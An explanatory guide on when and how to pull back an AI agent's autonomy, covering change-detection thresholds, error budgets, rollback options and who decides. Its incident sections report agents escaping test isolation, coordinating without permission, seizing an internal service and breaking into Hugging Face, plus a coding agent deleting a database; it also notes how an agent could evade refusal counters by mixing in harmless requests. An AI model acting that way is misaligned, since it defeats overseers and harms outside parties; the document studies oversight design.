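The bet uses the same numbers as Wald's test, since 0.916 and −0.031 are the logarithms of 2.5 and 0.969. It also has the same weakness. After a good month, the account is almost empty and takes weeks to recover. The CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proposes a compromise, a CUSUM whose threshold rises over time.

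Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed an anytime-valid test for a deployed model's error rate. It has three parts:

1. Calculate an upper limit for the error rate before deployment, to allow for the limited number of cases.
2. Add a tolerance, which is the increase the operator is willing to ignore.
3. After each new case or batch, calculate a lower limit for the error rate since deployment, using a method that allows for repeated looks. Raise the alarm if it exceeds the sum of the first two.

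For the refund agent, 600 corrections in 30,000 cases give an upper limit of about 2.2% for the correction rate. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm goes off once the retailer can be confident that the rate since launch is above 3.2%.

This test ignores changes that do no harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas took a model trained on clean images of handwritten digits and gave it several kinds of distorted image. Only shifting the digits consistently reduced its accuracy, though a person would arguably consider that the mildest distortion. An alarm based on how unusual the images looked could easily have gone off for distortions that didn't consistently reduce accuracy.

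But the test averages everything since launch, so it is slow to detect a late decline. If the refund agent ran at 2% for 100 days and then at 5%, the average would take another 67 days to pass 3.2%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and acting on the first alarm. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average time between false alarms, as in a CUSUM.

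### When corrections come in bunches

Every figure so far assumes that corrections are independent, but a wrong price in the catalogue may cause several bad refunds in one afternoon. Suppose corrections always came in pairs, with the overall rate still at 2%. The rule of 10 corrections in a day would then give a false alarm every 20 days instead of every 134. The CUSUM with a threshold of 11.5 would give one about once a year instead of once in 150 years.

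In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a betting-style alarm to decide when software that corrects forecasts should adapt faster. On artificial, independent data, the alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data series, it went off in all 135 runs, although the theoretical limit was about 7. Changes over time in some of the real series may explain some of those alarms, but the alarm also went off in all 60 runs of the complete system on artificial series with no change in them. This suggests that the system's own adjustments had made its successive scores depend on one another.

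The automatic response caused most of the harm. During one difficult stretch of weather data, alarms triggered it repeatedly, and at the worst moment the error was 12 times as large as without the alarm. A rollback to clerks is much less drastic, but an organisation should still work out how much harm its response would do when the alarm is wrong.

The retailer can check for bunching before it relies on any of these rules. It can split the 30,000 cases from the approval phase into 150 batches of 200 consecutive cases and count the batches with 10 or more corrections. If the cases are independent, it should find about one. If it finds eight, corrections probably come in pairs or larger groups, and it should raise the threshold until none of those batches triggers the alarm. A random sample spread over the day also helps, because it picks up fewer cases from the same bad afternoon.

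A changing mix of requests can also cause false alarms. Suppose clerks correct 6.5% of decisions on electronics, which make up a tenth of requests, and 1.5% of the rest, so the overall rate is 2%. If electronics rise to 30% of requests after Christmas, the overall rate reaches 3%, even though the agent handles both types as well as before. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients considerably affects the number of false alarms. Hospitals allow for this by giving each patient an expected risk, and the retailer could give each type of request its own expected correction rate.

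The auditors' standard may also change, particularly if the auditor is a language model. Li's solution is to have the judging model rescore a fixed set of human-scored cases at regular intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the model's scores means the judge has changed. This method identified a new version of the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In the other 10, a company might have rolled back a healthy product.

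### Error budgets and two speeds of alarm

Software companies often use a simpler method. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the share of requests the company will allow to fail. The *burn rate* is how fast the service uses up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

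Google recommends separate alarms for fast and slow use of the error budget. An urgent alarm calls out an engineer at once if the service uses 2% of its budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If it uses 10% in three days, someone deals with it on the next working day. Each alarm also checks a shorter window, a twelfth as long for the urgent ones, so that it stops soon after the problem does.

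The refund agent's budget could be a correction rate of 3%, or 180 corrections in a month's 6,000 audits. The agent normally uses 120 of these. At a correction rate of 5%, it would use up the budget in 18 days.

Google's starting numbers work for services with a tiny error rate and very many requests, but they don't suit this budget. An alarm set at a burn rate of 14.4 would go off only when auditors were correcting 43% of decisions, and customers would have noticed by then. The three-day alarm would need only 18 corrections in 600 audits, so a sound agent would trigger it in about 6% of three-day periods.

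The two speeds are still useful with different numbers. For the slow alarm, the retailer could count corrections every ten days and act if there are 56 or more in 2,000 audits. A sound agent would trigger this alarm about once every three years, and an agent with a 3% correction rate would have about a 70% chance of doing so in each ten-day period.

For the fast alarm, the retailer could treat 10 corrections in a day as a reason to audit another 200 of that day's cases, and roll back only if those also contain 10 or more. If cases are independent, false alarms would fall from one in 134 days to about one in 18,000. An agent with a 5% correction rate would still be caught in three or four days on average. This rule performs nearly as well as the CUSUM with a threshold of 11.5 and is much easier to explain. However, bunched corrections would undermine it more, because both samples come from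 the same day.

### Choosing a threshold from its costs

*Quickest Change Detection* describes how Albert Shiryaev made the choice by minimising the average delay plus a penalty for false alarms. The retailer can do a rougher version of this calculation with the figures it already has. An unsound agent costs $40,000 a month, or about $1,330 a day. If a false alarm puts a sound agent back in the approval phase for two months, the retailer loses $20,000 of the extra gain from autonomy. Suppose it also expects the correction rate to jump to 5% once a year, and treats an agent at 5% as unsound.

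| Rule | False alarms a year | Their cost | Cost of the delay | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 corrections in a day | 2.7 | $54,500 | $2,400 | $56,900 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.8 | 0.7 | $14,600 | $2,500 | $17,100 |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 0.03 | $600 | $3,800 | $4,400 |
| CUSUM, threshold 11.5 | Under 0.01 | $100 | $4,400 | $4,500 |

The daily count would cost nearly half of the $120,000 that autonomy earns in a year, almost entirely through false alarms. The best CUSUM threshold is just above 10, but 11.5 costs hardly more and gives better protection if corrections come in bunches. If they came in pairs, a threshold of 10 would give a false alarm about every five months, and 11.5 about once a year.

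The costs are guesses, but the best threshold isn't very sensitive to them. If a false alarm cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the best threshold would fall only from about 10 to about 8, because raising the threshold by one makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only about 60 audited cases to the delay. Whether the harm from a decline is reversible matters more, because even with the lowest threshold, the alarm comes too late to prevent permanent damage on the first day.

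Having several rules also means more false alarms. The retailer might settle on these:

| Signal | Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 2 within 3,500 random audits | 2 years |
| Corrections, sharp rise | CUSUM at 11.5 | 150 years |
| Corrections, slow rise | 56 in ten days | 3 years |
| Planted errors | Auditors find 33 or fewer of 50 in ten days | 2 years |

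Together they would give a false alarm about every nine months, assuming that corrections are independent and the agent makes serious errors at half the permitted rate. Each extra limit for a type of request would shorten that interval, so a retailer with many categories needs a higher threshold for each. It shouldn't drop the category limits instead, because in Li's tests, pooling all topics left a mild decline in one topic undetected at every audit budget tried, while separate tests for each topic detected it.

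### When there are too few cases

A CUSUM designed to catch a jump from 2% to 12% in the correction rate for disputed charges would need about 40 audited cases, which would take four days if each day's audits include only about ten. The retailer could cut this to about a day by auditing all of each day's 50 disputed charges. Auditing every case is often the cheapest way to speed up detection in a small category.

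Some tasks are too rare even for that. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated CUSUM monitoring for German hospitals, including small ones with seven relevant patients a year. Most of the small hospitals' charts raised no alarm within the year even though performance had worsened. In one group of low-risk patients, the calculated threshold was zero, so the alarm went off for every patient.

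Google suggests several ways to deal with services that get few requests:

- Artificial requests provide more data, but they can hide a fault that affects only real customers.
- Similar services can share one alarm, although a complete failure of one of them may then go unnoticed.
- The company can change the service so that a single failure does less harm.

A cheaper judge can also make a small audit budget cover more cases. Li had a cheap model score every case and a more expensive one check a sample to correct the cheap model's bias. In simulations, this caught declines confined to one topic at about a third of the cost of scoring every case with the expensive model. It doesn't increase the number of cases available to score, however.

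Suppose the agent also handles 20 refunds a month for corporate customers. Collecting 30,000 clean cases would take 125 years, so the retailer will never have enough data to show that the agent makes fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 on these refunds. It could extend the one-day hold to every corporate payment and investigate each mistake individually. If a mistake would be too costly even with those measures, corporate refunds should stay in the approval phase permanently.

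## Deciding how far to step back and who gives the order

Suppose the alarm for disputed charges goes off. The retailer could have clerks approve disputed charges, return the whole agent to the approval phase, or switch it off. Disputed charges make up only 50 of the agent's 1,000 daily requests, so restricting them alone would cause little disruption, and most managers would readily order it. But if the cause is a bad model update, the other 950 requests may have the same fault in a milder form, and the agent would keep handling them as before.

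For each threshold, the retailer therefore has to write down how much autonomy the agent loses, who can order the reduction, and how long that person may take to do so.

### From one blocked action to a full stop

| Response | For the refund agent | When it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one type of action | The agent can no longer edit accounts | The fault lies in one tool or permission | The agent may find another way to the same result |
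| Cap the volume | The agent pays at most 60 refunds an hour | Errors could multiply faster than people can check | Every bad refund under the cap |
| Require approval for one type of action | A clerk approves each account edit | The action is useful but the agent's judgement about it is in doubt | Errors the clerk misses |
| Return one task to an earlier phase | Clerks approve all disputed charges | The evidence about one type of request has failed | The same fault in other requests |
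| Return the whole agent to an earlier phase | Clerks approve all 1,000 cases a day | The evidence about the whole agent has failed or no longer applies | Errors the clerks miss, in much greater volume |
| Suspend the agent | Clerks start each case from scratch | The agent did something it should have been unable to do | Customers wait longer |
| Restore an older version | Engineers reinstall last month's model | The trouble began with an update | Causes outside the software |

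The retailer can combine these. After a bad update, it might reinstall the old model and have clerks approve everything until they know the old model still works.

The retailer can choose the size of the response by looking at which claim failed. A jump in corrections for disputed charges contradicts only what the retailer believed about disputed charges. If the agent changes an account it had no permission to touch, the limits themselves don't work, and suspending the agent is justified because everything else it is allowed to do depends on those limits. After a switch to a new model, the earlier evidence no longer applies to any of the agent's work, but the switch doesn't reveal a fault, so returning the agent to the approval phase is enough.

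Often nobody knows at first how far the fault reaches. If the possible harm is permanent, the retailer should start with a wide restriction and narrow it later, because a night of delayed refunds is easier to fix than an erased order history. For small overpayments, it can reasonably start with a narrow one.

### Deployment corrections

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed similar options for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They were concerned with catastrophic risks that appear only after release, and borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity teams. A *deployment correction* is a restriction that the developer places on a model already in use. They sorted these restrictions into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and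 shutdown.

One of the 20 entries in their list is limiting a model's autonomy. A developer might stop the model from setting itself new sub-goals, or let it answer questions but not carry out tasks. Another entry is limiting the tools the model can use. Most of the remaining entries, such as blocking a user's account, leave the model's autonomy unchanged. The scheme works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download.

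In one of their invented scenarios, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions between 1 and 2 a.m., and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Once customers have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, who still get wrong answers about 15% of the time. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

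The 3% limit is looser than it looks because, in the scenario, only about a tenth of the wrong answers reach a person who could mark them. If the 3% is a share of all answers, the limit can't be reached until roughly 30% of all answers are wrong. The team leader's authority is the better part of the design, because it established beforehand that someone on the night shift could take the most drastic step available.

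O'Brien and colleagues also recommend low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering the model's output, and high thresholds for shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, places deployment corrections within a wider set of overlapping defences and repeats that these corrections need preset thresholds and continuous monitoring. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposals. Companies have since adopted several such mechanisms, and one serious incident has shown where they were missing.

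### When software should act without asking

O'Brien and colleagues want corrections that are "executed when needed but otherwise do not happen". They favour automatic responses where a failure would happen too fast for people to respond, or where a company has promised to act at a threshold and wants to be sure that it does. They also want people to be able to act, because some problems will not cross any threshold set in advance.

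Speed matters less for the refund agent than for many others. It receives a request about every 86 seconds, so a manager who takes half an hour to decide lets through about 21 more requests. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. Harm that fast has to be blocked in advance, because no stop order would arrive in time, even through OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

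Software also needs a criterion it can check, such as whether a payment appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log. It can't judge whether an engineer's explanation of a serious error is sound.

The response has to be tolerable when the alarm is false, because automatic responses can do harm. An automatic correction made Han and Qu's weather forecasts 12 times worse at one point. The retailer can tolerate mistakenly holding refunds for a few hours, but not permanently deleting the agent's model.

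These considerations often favor having software impose a short restriction at once and a person decide what follows. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one such product, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation over a possible problem, but a flag means only that the actions need review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation, that come before the human response to the company's own internal alerts. Such layers spare people many false alarms, but each can also filter out a true one.

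Some decisions do need a person from the start. Security staff sometimes let an intrusion continue for a while to learn who is behind it and what they want. The retailer might do the same with a suspected fraud ring, as long as it holds the payments in the meantime.

The system that enforces the restrictions can fail as well. OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. The retailer could do the same by having the payment system accept the agent's refunds only while it receives a signal every minute that the agent still has permission. Without that signal, the agent could keep paying refunds after losing permission if the permission software crashed. The drawback is that every such crash also stops refunds from an agent that is working properly.

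### Two counters already in use

Two widely used coding agents have built-in regression criteria. One is Claude Code, whose auto mode uses a classifier to check the agent's actions in place of the user and block risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent falls back to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The blocks are the signal, the two counts are the thresholds, and the return to the approval phase is the response.

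Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use a second agent to review requests to go beyond its normal limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex issues a warning and interrupts the turn (its work on one instruction). Claude Code instead hands the approvals back to the user.

Each product pairs a count of consecutive refusals with a broader count. If the checker refused 5% of actions at random, three refusals in a row would take about 8,400 actions on average. Claude Code's twentieth block would come after about 400, so a long session will eventually reach that limit even if nothing has changed. Codex's moving window avoids this because any given 50 reviews have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing ten denials. But an agent that keeps trying something forbidden once in every ten requests would never reach ten denials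 within the window.

A stuck agent with half its requests refused would reach three denials in a row after about 14 requests. It could delay this by mixing in harmless requests, because in Codex any review that doesn't end in denial resets the consecutive count. The window is meant to catch this. If denials and approvals alternated, the tenth denial would come at the 19th review.

Codex also distinguishes a reviewer's failure to answer in time from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. A retailer needs to make the same distinction between a monitor that flags a problem and one that fails to respond.

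Both companies limit how far a user can overrule the checker. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action. The reviewer sees that approval and may still refuse, and the approval doesn't cover similar actions later. In Claude Code, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These are good models for exceptions to a regression criterion, because one exception doesn't weaken the rule for the next case.

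Codex's counter covers only a single turn, and Claude Code's covers only a session. A developer who starts again each time could run into the same problem every day for a month without either counter showing the pattern. An organisation running many of these agents should count how often the counters trip and treat a rise as a stop signal for the whole group. It is a separate question whether a user who takes back the approvals catches more than the classifier did.

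### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. It was supposed to run in isolation, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which gives these dates:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
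- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that the agents were communicating. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 July.** Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked credentials and made repairs.
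- **7 July.** The tests resumed. By the next day, agents had internet access again.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected its own agents to the break-in and stopped the tests.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known of its agents' part in the attack for about a week.

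The staff had three chances to stop. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead.

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June. Singh (2026) says in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its remedies.

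### What a rule would have had to say

A rule that would have stopped the work is easy to write with hindsight. "Stop if agents cheat" would have stopped it, but OpenAI reports that most cheating in its training consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A company that stopped for every instance could do very little training. A fair rule must be one that somebody could have written in April without knowing about Hugging Face.

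There is a good candidate. The safety of the tests rested on a claim that agents in isolated runs could not reach the internet or one another. One counterexample was enough to refute it, and the team that saw the activity in May had one. The rule might have read: *if an agent reaches a network or another agent that its run does not permit, stop that run, check every run with the same access, and tell a named person the same day.*

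To apply it, staff would have needed a record of what each run was allowed to do, because some runs had permission for limited web access and others didn't. Without such a record, a responder can't easily tell a breach from ordinary work.

The duty to tell a named person may have mattered more in May than the duty to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand what it meant. Singh argues that each group had a partial view: a researcher saw odd model behaviour, the security system detected suspicious credentials or traffic, and an infrastructure operator saw a faulty service. If one person had received all these reports, they would have seen the outage on 4 July as the third episode in six weeks.

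The alert on 27 June is the hardest case. O'Brien and colleagues divide alerts into true positives, false positives and *benign positives*, which are real but come from approved activity, such as a test break-in. A hacking test sets off hacking alerts, so once responders had traced the activity to the test, they had a true and innocent explanation. A rule based on what had caused the alert would have let the run continue. Responders would have needed a rule based on whether the activity had stayed within the limits of the test.

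The decision to resume on 7 July needed a different rule, which could have required someone to explain why the agents had taken over the service before anyone restarted them. The responders had repaired the service, but the same agents went back to the same tasks with the same habits. In cybersecurity terms, the responders had contained the damage without removing its cause. For the same reason, if the staff had stopped the run on 27 June, made a repair and restarted it two days later, the break-in might just have happened on other dates.

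Nobody can work out how many false alarms the isolation rule would have caused without knowing how often agents breached their limits without causing harm. If this happened every week, the rule would have caused frequent, disruptive false alarms, although weekly breaches would also show that the company's isolation was unreliable.

The decisions in June and July went ahead even though OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, had a section on detecting, triaging and responding to critical safety incidents.

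### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

On 27 June the run continued because nobody judged a stop to be necessary. OpenAI has since made pausing the default when its monitors flag the most serious kind of behaviour, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. The system pages staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

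OpenAI aims to send the page within 30 minutes. With another 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds for Control Room to act, an agent could run for about an hour after the monitor first flagged it. That is faster than in July, when eight days passed between the first compromise of Hugging Face and the alert that led to the investigation. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged don't respond, and eventually wants shutdown for severe issues to happen without human involvement. The safeguards it published in November partly do this by stopping work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

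The rule's effect depends on what counts as a "false positive". The alert on 27 June detected real activity, so a strict reading of the rule would have forced a pause. But if responders may count approved activity as a false positive, they could repeat the June decision in good conscience, reasoning that the activity was only the hacking test. The rule should say that a known cause does not cancel an alert unless the activity was also permitted.

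The rule also applies only to alerts that someone has classed as severe. OpenAI is drawing up severity triggers, which will define the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response to each level. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list was written in August, so it is unsurprising that these examples closely match the events of May and June. The next incident may look different, so the list needs a catch-all for behaviour that nobody can explain.

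OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring was not running on the tests in July, and OpenAI has since tuned it to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would catch new kinds. A lack of early warning wasn't the main problem, because the on-call staff had an alert 14 days before agents compromised Hugging Face and decided to carry on.

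The company is also defining *decision rights*, which will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders, or approve a restart.

A stop order has to reach everything it is meant to stop. OpenAI ended the hacking tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 29 July it found one more version still running. An operator who wants to pause an agent within minutes needs to have a complete list of where it runs before an alarm is raised.

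### What a pause costs

Pausing by default is expensive if pauses are long. OpenAI says its response, which included pausing some of its training, caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. Halting a test for an afternoon matters much less, since staff can usually run it again.

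The refund agent loses the retailer about $1,330 a day if it is unsound and earns an extra $333 a day if it is sound. Sending it back to approval for a day is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is unsound exceeds 20% (333 ÷ 1,667).

The alarm at 10 corrections in a day goes off falsely about 2.7 times a year, and the retailer expects one real decline a year, so about 27% of alarms are real. That is enough to justify a day of approval while auditors check more cases. If those checks clear the agent within the day, false alarms cost about $900 a year, compared with $54,500 when each one led to two months of approval. An alarm at 8 corrections would go off falsely about 18 times for each real decline. Only 5% of its alarms would be real, so the better response is to audit more cases without reducing the agent's autonomy.

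The break-even point falls as the possible harm grows. If a day of unsound operation does 100 times as much damage as a day's pause, pausing is worthwhile once the probability that the operation is unsound reaches 1%. A company that runs hacking tests near other people's systems is probably closer to that case than to the retailer's. Most of the damage also falls on others, which is a reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the company.

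Another problem with frequent pauses is that people adapt to them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see many false alarms start to treat every alarm as false. If a severe label triggers a pause and a moderate one doesn't, staff under pressure will also label more and more alerts moderate. Someone outside the team should therefore review a sample of the alerts that responders downgraded.

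A pause can be harder to order when customers depend on the model. Pulling a widely used model may break products built on it, and in some industries that could endanger lives. Contracts also often promise a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write exceptions into those contracts and agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, so that nobody restarts a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. The retailer likewise promises customers how quickly it will pay refunds. If it promises payment within an hour, every rollback at night will break that promise.

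### Who decides

The people who can stop a system need not be the same people who can restart it. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to halt production, and Amazon lets customer-support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in this way. Doing so is useful early on, when a junior employee may be the only person who has seen the problem. As with near-miss reports, it works only if employees aren't harmed for speaking up.

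Restarting calls for more independence, because the people who ran the test want its results and those who repaired the service want to believe the repair worked. Singh proposes that OpenAI's safety team assess the findings of both research and security staff before any work resumes. The team could demand changes beyond the broken part and withhold approval if the evidence is too weak. The company would also have to record its reasons for each restart. Singh is concerned about the kind of normalisation of deviance that preceded the Challenger disaster.

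OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly achieves this, since it involves the safety, security and research teams. Read literally, the rule requires a pause if they disagree, because they haven't established that the alert is false. But all three teams work for a company that wants the research to continue. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to its leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Neither group could easily reach a decision within 30 minutes at night.

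Outsiders are more independent but slower. AstraZeneca paused a trial of its Covid-19 vaccine after a participant fell ill, and needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue. Outsiders may also depend on a company for access. Singh notes that METR stands by its report's conclusions but acknowledges that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some of its judgements while drafting and redacting the report.

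For most operators, it is sensible to let anyone reduce an agent's autonomy for a short time, to have a named person outside the project decide whether the reduction continues, and to have the manager who argued for autonomy give evidence but not help make the decision. The named person needs a deputy, because faults can occur while they are away.

### The refund agent's criteria

The retailer chooses its head of payment risk to give the order, because that person does not report to the manager who proposed the agent and has a budget that doesn't depend on the agent. When the threshold is a plain fact or a finished calculation, software imposes the response and then notifies the head of payment risk. When someone has to weigh the evidence, that person has a deadline, and the stricter option takes effect if it passes without a decision. Each response also covers refunds already in the one-day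 hold.

A slow rise in corrections gets a milder response than a sharp one. The system steps back to the review-afterwards phase, where clerks check all 1,000 daily cases instead of 200. The extra checks give better evidence of whether the rise is real. At a correction rate of 3%, clerks would make about 90 corrections in three days, compared with 60 at the normal rate of 2%. If the cases are independent, that gap is too large to put down to chance.

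When auditors miss too many planted errors, different auditors first review a sample of the cases the original auditors passed. If nobody can do that within a week, the retailer no longer knows how well the agent works and has to treat it as unproven.

Clerks don't work at night, so when the agent returns to the approval phase after hours, its refunds wait until the morning shift. The thresholds for errors and corrections come from the earlier calculations, and the retailer chose the deadlines itself.

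| Signal | Threshold | Response | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the agent's permissions | One | Suspend the agent | Automatic | At once |
| Change of model, instructions, tools or framework | Any change not on the agreed list of minor ones | Whole agent to the approval phase | Automatic | Before the first affected case |
| Serious errors in the random sample | 2 within 3,500 audits | Whole agent to the approval phase | Automatic | At once |
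| Any other serious error, including a large refund cancelled during the hold | Nobody can explain it | Approval for every case of that type | Head of payment risk | One working day, then automatic |
| Corrections, sharp rise | CUSUM at 11.5 | Whole agent to the approval phase; older version too if the rise followed an update | Automatic for the phase, duty engineer for the version | At once for the phase, one working day for the version |
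| Corrections, one type of request | That type's own CUSUM alarm | Approval for that type | Automatic | At once |
| Corrections, slow rise | 56 in ten days | Whole agent to the review-afterwards phase | Head of payment risk | Two working days, then automatic |
| Planted errors | Auditors find 33 or fewer of 50 in ten days | Fresh auditors reread 400 cases | Head of payment risk | Five working days, then the approval phase with fresh clerks |
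| Silent monitor | One hourly test alert fails | Whole agent to the approval phase | Duty engineer | 30 minutes to restore the monitor, then automatic |
| Too few audits | Fewer than 150 in a day | Auditors make up the shortfall | Head of payment risk | Next working day, then the review-afterwards phase |
| Concern raised by any employee | None | Approval for that type of case | The employee | At once; the head of payment risk reviews it within one working day |

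## Checking that closer supervision is safer

Seven of the retailer's eleven criteria can trigger a rollback in which clerks approve refunds before the agent pays them. These criteria rely on clerks usually stopping the bad refunds they see. If clerks approve nearly everything, a rollback delays customers and costs money while most of the errors still go through. It could even let more errors through if the clerks replace an automatic check that was catching more than they do.

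### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared human approval with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. As they worked, they approved or refused the agent's requests for permission. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

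The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
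| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Replacing the classifier with a person would have let through 794 more than the classifier did. An operator that returns an agent to human approval should therefore keep its automatic checks running. The same applies to Claude Code's fallback to manual approvals. A user who has just left auto mode may be more alert than one who has clicked through 50 prompts, but even early on, testers caught only 17%, far below the classifier's 89%.

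Developers working on their own projects might check more carefully than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may not have known what was normal in an unfamiliar environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the command was meant to be obvious. The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall gap, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier.

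A bigger gap is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless commands, though it reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block. As Willison points out, the classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

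### What happens in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they aren't checking, since most of the commands are probably safe. The retailer's clerks approve 98% of drafts at the normal correction rate, and they may be reading every one. But when the agent presents a whole plan, Claude Code's users reject it 39% of the time.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have also switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A return to manual approval may not last long if the user can leave it with one click, so the retailer's approval screen shouldn't have an "approve all" button.

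Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

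This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Developers working on live databases may prefer manual approval, and serious harm would then be more common in their sessions however well they checked. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would fall even if the amount of serious harm stayed the same. Still, the comparison makes it harder to dismiss the experiment's result as something that happens only with hired testers.

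### Fewer and larger decisions

A fallback made of many small approvals may be worse than the autonomy it replaces. If a bad update raises the refund agent's error rate to 5%, or 50 errors a day, clerks who catch 80% of errors would let 10 through, while clerks as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let about 43 through. Checking refunds differs from writing code, so the retailer shouldn't assume its clerks would miss as many errors as the testers did, but it does need to measure their catch rate with seeded cases.

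A rollback is also harder to justify when clerks catch fewer errors. With attentive clerks, a day in the approval phase was worthwhile if the chance that the agent was unsound exceeded 20%. If clerks prevent only half of the expected loss, that chance must exceed about 33%.

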